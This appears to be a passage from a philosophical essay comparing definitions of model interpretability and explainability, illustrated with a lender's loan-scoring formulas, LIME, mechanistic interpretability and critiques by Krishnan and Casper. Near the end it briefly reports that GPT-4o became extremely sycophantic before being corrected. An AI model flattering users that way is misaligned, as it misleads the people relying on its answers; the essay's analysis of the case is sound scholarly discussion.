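Räz asks which properties of simple models let people grasp them. In a linear model, each weight shows how much its variable counts, and the contributions add up separately. With one or two variables, people can also picture the model as a straight line or a flat surface. The same change also has the same effect everywhere. If another month's savings adds a point to one applicant's score, it adds a point to every applicant's score. People can therefore learn how the whole model behaves by trying small changes in one place.

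This doesn't work for the lender's decision tree, which considers savings only for applicants with less than two years in the job. An applicant with three years in the job and one missed payment could try any amount of savings and see no effect. That applicant would learn nothing from this about applicants with one year in the job, for whom the fourth month's savings can decide the outcome.

People grasp a tree from the top down, looking first at how it divides applicants into four groups and then at the decision for each group. A drawing of the tree helps even if there are too many variables to graph the function, and people can ignore any variable the tree doesn't use. Räz describes linear models and trees as different paradigms of interpretability, since people grasp the form of a linear model's formula but the form of a tree's division into groups.

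Trees are interpretable only if they are small. A tree with enough questions can fit any set of past loans perfectly, however complicated the pattern. Since Räz treats interpretability as a matter of degree, he doesn't need an exact cutoff for "small".

Additive models keep one of the advantages of linear models. Suppose the lender gives a point for each month's savings up to six months and nothing for any further months:

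score = 2j − 3m + min(s, 6)

A seventh month of savings adds nothing, so small changes in one place no longer reveal the whole function. But the effect of savings still doesn't depend on the job or the missed payments, so a single graph can show it. People grasp such a model by seeing from the formula that it consists of separate parts, then looking at a graph of each part.

Another kind of model, called MARS (multivariate adaptive regression splines), allows variables to interact. It adds up pieces that are zero on one side of some value and follow a straight line on the other, as well as products of such pieces. A small one might be

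score = 2j − 3m + max(0, 2 − j) × max(0, s − 3)

Here savings count only for applicants who have less than two years in the job and more than three months' savings. Someone with one year in the job, no missed payments and five months' savings scores 2 + 1 × 2 = 4 points and gets the loan. If we sort the pieces by how many variables they contain, we can see at once that missed payments act alone, whereas the job and savings also act together.

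MARS is meant to be interpretable, but it relies on a choice that looks much like a stipulation. Training first builds a model that is too large, then removes pieces until accuracy and simplicity are in balance. The measure of simplicity counts both variables and splits. Räz points out that no theory determines how much weight each should get, so someone has to choose the weights.

From these four kinds of model, Räz extracts four things that generally make a model harder to grasp:

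- It has more input variables.
- It is larger, with more terms or more questions.
- The effect of a single variable follows a more complicated curve.
- More variables interact, or they interact in more complicated ways.

An additive model may have complicated curves and no interactions, while a MARS model has straight pieces and several interactions. There is no common scale for deciding which is easier to grasp. Defining "interpretable" by a threshold would require combining the four into a single number and then justifying a cut-off, which Räz doubts is possible. Deep neural networks do badly on all four, so we can rank them low without settling how to combine the four.

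Räz still thinks that we can be precise about one class of models at a time. For an additive model, we can state exactly what people can learn (the separate effect of each variable) and how they learn it (from the formula and the graphs). Such a statement is more useful to an applicant than the word "interpretable", because they can compare it with what they want to know.

However, the analysis covers only models that return a number and leaves yes-or-no decisions for later work. In the loan formula, another month's savings always adds a point to the score, but it changes the decision only for applicants who were just short of 4. Räz also relies on mathematical properties and on textbook claims about which models are interpretable. Slack and colleagues' participants were worse at predicting the effect of changing an input with a logistic regression than with a tree, perhaps because the regression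 takes more arithmetic. This may be surprising if linear models are easy to grasp by changing the inputs. The properties Räz describes still show how someone could grasp a model, but experiments are needed to find out how many people do.

### Explanations that simplify

Fleisher defines a model as interpretable for a stakeholder if and only if that stakeholder can understand it "to a sufficient degree". Stakeholders include the people who build a model, use it or are affected by it. A model is explainable to a stakeholder if it comes with a method whose output enables them to understand why the model made its decision. Stakeholders have this understanding if they accept the explanation and can use its information about causes.

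Under these definitions, a black box can be explainable even if nobody can follow its calculations. A method called LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case to be explained and runs the black box on each one. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients serve as the explanation.

The lender's small network computes the score 3 × max(0, j − 2m) + 2 × max(0, s − j). An applicant with three years in the job (j = 3), one missed payment (m = 1) and two months' savings (s = 2) scores 3. Suppose LIME only makes copies of this applicant with j within half a year of the original, s within half a month, and at most one missed payment. The network's scores for these copies fit the formula 3j − 6m exactly. From this formula the applicant can correctly learn that the network would have given them 4.5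 if they had been in the job another half-year.

Critics call such explanations rationalisations, because the linear model calculates differently from the network and sometimes gives different answers. Babic and colleagues say the explanations produce only "ersatz understanding". Fleisher replies that good scientific models share both features. The ideal gas law treats a gas as if its molecules took up almost no space and did not attract one another. No such molecules exist, but students who learn the law understand gases better. A model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Such a model makes one pattern visible by leaving out or distorting most of what happens.

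This is a good reply, but scientists know when the gas law stops being accurate, while the applicant doesn't know when LIME's formula does. As with the attribution methods discussed earlier, the applicant may wrongly conclude that saving more is useless, because savings don't appear in 3j − 6m. According to a condition from the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig, which Beisbart and Räz mention, researchers can use a false model without believing anything false as long as they are aware of how it goes wrong. A lender that sends simplified explanations should therefore also explain where they stop being accurate.

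Whether a simplification is acceptable depends on its purpose. Fleisher describes a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the picture. LIME exposed this, and an engineer looking for such faults can tolerate some inaccuracy in the explanation. Fleisher sets a stricter standard for the reasons a lender owes an applicant. If the lender cites a low income but something else determined the decision, it has not given the applicant a justification.

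### Interpretation as a step from one explanation to another

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, in *What is Interpretability?*, use four kinds of explanation to argue that neural networks are already explainable. One kind explains a network's output by deducing it from all the weights, the input values and the rule for choosing an answer. Nobody could follow this deduction for a large network, but they argue that its length doesn't stop it from being an explanation. They make the same argument about statistical explanations and two kinds of causal explanation. People still lack understanding, which depends on the reader as well as the explanation.

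There are several ways to interpret such an explanation, which means turning it into a more understandable one:

- The new explanation can give the meaning of a variable. In a medical example, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher replace *v* with "radiologically white tissue". A lender does the same when it replaces v<sub>2</sub> with "missed payments" in the renamed loan formula.
- It can cover fewer cases. For applicants whose savings in months do not exceed their years in the job, the lender's small network reduces to 3 × max(0, j − 2m).
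- It can approximate the original. A decision tree can imitate a neural network as closely as anyone likes, but close imitations of useful networks tend to be very large.
- It can have the same content in a more familiar form. Equivalent explanations may differ in how understandable they are, just as a reader may understand a sentence in English but not in Finnish.

Beisbart and Räz called this distinction between explainability and interpretability "rather stipulative". They would treat the two words as synonyms and define both in terms of understanding. Their complaint raises the possibility that a philosopher's definition, like a technical one, can save only the word.

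The objection seems to hold for "explainable". If a model is explainable whenever someone could in principle deduce its outputs, then every network is explainable, even if no one understands it. A refused applicant who asks for an explainable model and hears that all models are explainable has learned nothing. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher would answer that the applicant should have asked for an explanation they can understand. That is reasonable, but it confirms that their definition of "explainable" does not answer the applicant's question.

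Their definition of interpretation stays closer to the question because it mentions understanding, but it requires only that understanding improve. Someone who cut a billion-step deduction to half a billion steps might make it slightly more understandable, and would then have interpreted it, even though an applicant still couldn't follow it.

### Whether "understanding" only moves the problem

Krishnan objects that defining "interpretable" as "understandable" leaves "understandable" unexplained. Räz sees the same danger in defining it by grasping, and so looks for specific abilities. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher concede that we must decide which features of explanations produce understanding before we can judge whether an interpretation has succeeded.

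Defining interpretability through understanding has a clear advantage over limiting the number of variables. A model with seven meaningless variables can satisfy such a limit, but under Fleisher's definition it is not interpretable for people who can't understand it. Researchers can also test understanding by asking people questions, such as what an applicant's score would be with one fewer missed payment. Philosophers still disagree about whether understanding is a kind of knowledge and what exactly grasping is, but researchers can use these questions without waiting for them to agree, because an applicant who gets every one wrong does not understand the formula on any ability-based account.

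Fleisher does not say what degree of understanding is sufficient, or whether an applicant has to understand the calculation, the reasons for it or both. Anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer has to decide these points. Beisbart and Räz suggest a way to limit these decisions. People care about different questions, but once someone has chosen a question, whether an explanation answers it properly is a matter of fact. So a lender may have to stipulate what applicants should understand, but it can't stipulate that they understand it. By Carnap's requirements for replacing a concept, a definition through understanding does well on similarity and badly on exactness, whereas the technical criteria tend to do the opposite.

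### Defining a field by the explanations it produces

Some researchers define their field by the kind of explanation they are looking for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, discuss research that tries to find out how neural networks compute their outputs. They define this field as the practice of producing explanations with four properties:

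- Model-level explanations concern the network itself. They leave aside the rest of the product, such as the search tools that a chatbot uses.
- Ontic explanations refer to things that are really in the network, and not just to useful fictions.
- Causal-mechanistic explanations follow the process from input to output step by step, without gaps.
- Falsifiable explanations are open to refutation by evidence.

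This definition excludes the idealised explanations that Fleisher defends, since the network in the example doesn't contain the formula 3j − 6m. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that such explanations can be useful for prediction, but they want an explanation to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs, which they call explanatory faithfulness. Sutter and colleagues' theorem about unrestricted alignment maps makes this standard harder to apply, because anyone who uses it also has to specify which ways of translating a network's activations are allowed.

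None of the four properties involves a person, so an explanation could have all of them and still be too long or too strange for anyone to follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi address this with a separate conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of systems like these, and in its weak form they can understand most of it. The conjecture would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which humans could not understand under any translation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument that the conjecture is true, and they think the field cannot succeed if it is false.

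Ayonrinde and Jaburi are right to keep the definition and the conjecture apart. A researcher can adopt the definition to describe what the field does without assuming that anyone will understand the results. They add that the best explanation depends on the reader's concepts and purposes. For example, people who have to guarantee that a system is safe need a more precise explanation than people who only want to steer it. The four properties can't determine how much precision is enough.

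### Pursuing the goals directly

Krishnan recommends discussing the goals of interpretability instead of interpretability itself. According to Beisbart and Räz's account of the argument, interpretability is supposed to help people justify their use of models, prevent discrimination, and combine human judgment with a model's. All three goals can be stated without the word "interpretable". In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan argues that people who treat a lack of interpretability as the problem mistake one possible solution for the problem itself, and so overlook others.

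Suppose customers suspect that a lender's model discriminates against women. The lender could test for this without anyone understanding the model. It could take a thousand old applications, change only the applicant's recorded sex, and run them through the model again. It could also compare approval rates for men and women with similar records, in case another variable was standing in for sex.

The computer scientist Stephen Casper gives an engineer's version of this argument in *EIS II*. In 2015, users discovered that Google's image-recognition software often labelled black people as gorillas. Casper imagines two researchers who try to solve the problem. Alice, an expert on the inner workings of networks, finds neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces, and supports her hypothesis with five kinds of evidence. When another researcher uses her hypothesis to edit the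 network, it starts labelling gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data includes very few black people and suggests retraining the model on more representative data. This mostly solves the problem.

Casper concludes that interpretability tools are "fungible" with other techniques for examining and repairing models, such as measuring accuracy on test data or finding an input that makes a model fail. An earlier draft of the essay defined an interpretability tool as any method that helps predict or describe something new about a system. Casper thought it was acceptable but stopped caring about any particular definition.

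The story illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it, because Casper invented what happened to Alice and Bob. A reader of *EIS II* pointed out that Google's actual solution, at least as of 2018, was to stop its software from labelling anything as a gorilla. This removed the offensive labels without making the model better at recognising people. So people can meet a goal without correcting the underlying fault, much as a lender can meet a limit on variables without helping applicants.

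Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, describes a real case that supports Casper better. OpenAI's GPT-4o had become extremely sycophantic. People noticed this from its behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and corrected it by changing the model's training and system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody traced the fault to a particular part of the network.

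Potts nevertheless defends interpretability research. Anyone responsible for a model's safety today should rely mainly on testing how it behaves, but Potts expects such tests to fail eventually, as the stakes rise and the conditions become more adversarial. Researchers would then need other methods, which they have to start developing now. Krishnan could accept this argument for pursuing several solutions.

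Whether the repair of GPT-4o counts for or against interpretability depends partly on how we define the word. When discussing improvements to network design, Potts argues that informal analysis of how networks behave is "still interpretability work". By that standard, the repair was a success for interpretability. Yet Potts treats it as a case in which interpretability played no meaningful part, which is true only in a narrower sense of the word. The disagreement disappears if we drop the word and say that informal analysis found the causes.

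### Goals that lead back to understanding

People who start from the goals of interpretability sometimes end up wanting interpretable models anyway. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, observes that doctors rely on drugs and scanners whose workings they can't explain, so opacity alone can't be a sufficient objection to a model. Opacity matters when it gets in the way of some purpose. Grote concentrates on two purposes in medicine: making sure that a model works outside the conditions it was trained in, and helping doctors decide when to overrule it.

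Several models that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays relied on misleading clues, such as text on the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Developers could try to prevent this without understanding the model, by training it on more varied data or by removing the clues. Grote doubts that either would be enough on its own, because privacy rules limit the sharing of medical data and there are usually too many clues to remove. Grote therefore favours models that are interpretable by design, especially those that combine deep learning with interpretable parts.

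For patients, however, Grote recommends a general explanation of how the model functions, from their doctor or a consent form, so that they don't have to interpret charts and statistics themselves. Focusing on goals helps here because, if Grote had asked only whether the model was interpretable, it would have been easy to miss that doctors and patients need different things.

Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that transparency is the wrong aim even when the goal is fairness, trust or the ability to contest a decision. They would replace it with "algorithmic justifiability", an algorithm's ability to help people understand why its decision is correct. This brings understanding back into the definition, but people now have to understand the merits of the decision rather than how the model works. For example, a refused loan applicant might receive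 evidence that people who have missed payments are less likely to repay.

But if the lender has counted a payment as missed when the applicant made it, the decision may be wrong, and then no one can understand why it is correct. The applicant has to know what the lender counted to discover the mistake. Justifiability therefore can't entirely replace transparency, at least about the inputs.

The goals need definitions too. Suppose that 80 out of 100 older applicants would repay a loan, and 60 out of 100 younger ones would. A lender that could predict this perfectly and approved exactly those people would approve 80% of the older group and 60% of the younger. To approve 70% of each, it would have to refuse at least ten older people who would repay and approve at least ten younger people who would not. Whether the lender discriminates depends on what "discriminate" means, and the lender could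 stipulate whichever meaning suited it. Pursuing the goals therefore doesn't get rid of disputes about definitions, but it does at least make people argue about how the lender should treat its applicants.

### Reasons to keep the concept

Beisbart and Räz think that Krishnan gives up on interpretability too quickly. Interpretability may be a useful all-purpose means, like money, which people save before they know what they will spend it on. A lender that understands its own formula may be able to find a typing error, answer a complaint and adapt to a new law without a separate method for each.

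The comparison with money works only if understanding a model helps with most of the things people want to do. Experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, because seeing a short formula helped people predict its outputs but sometimes made them worse at correcting a serious mistake. Interpretability can still be useful for many purposes, but a lender with one particular goal should test whether it helps with that goal.

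Beisbart and Räz also consider whether interpretability is valuable in itself, since understanding is one of the main aims of science. They acknowledge that scientists want to understand things worth studying, and a lender's formula may not be one of them. The philosopher Emily Sullivan denies that scientists even need to understand a model before it can help them understand something else. In Sullivan's view, a model that recognises melanoma can improve our understanding of melanoma while remaining largely opaque, as long as there is good evidence of how the model relates to the disease.

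Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher defend the definition more modestly. They find it plausible that other solutions to the problems of opacity exist, but don't think this makes defining interpretability pointless. Engineers still need to know what makes a bridge safe, even if travellers can cross the river by ferry. Krishnan does not really deny this. The abstract of *Against Interpretability* recommends restating the discussion in terms of goals "where possible", and describes interpretability as a means to something else in many cases, not all.

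When someone wants to contest a decision, as the Austrian phone customer did, understanding is part of the goal. If a lender replaces the question of whether its model is interpretable with whether refused customers can find a wrong entry in their records, it is still asking what people can understand. But it has specified which people and what they need to understand, so it can test this by showing them their records.
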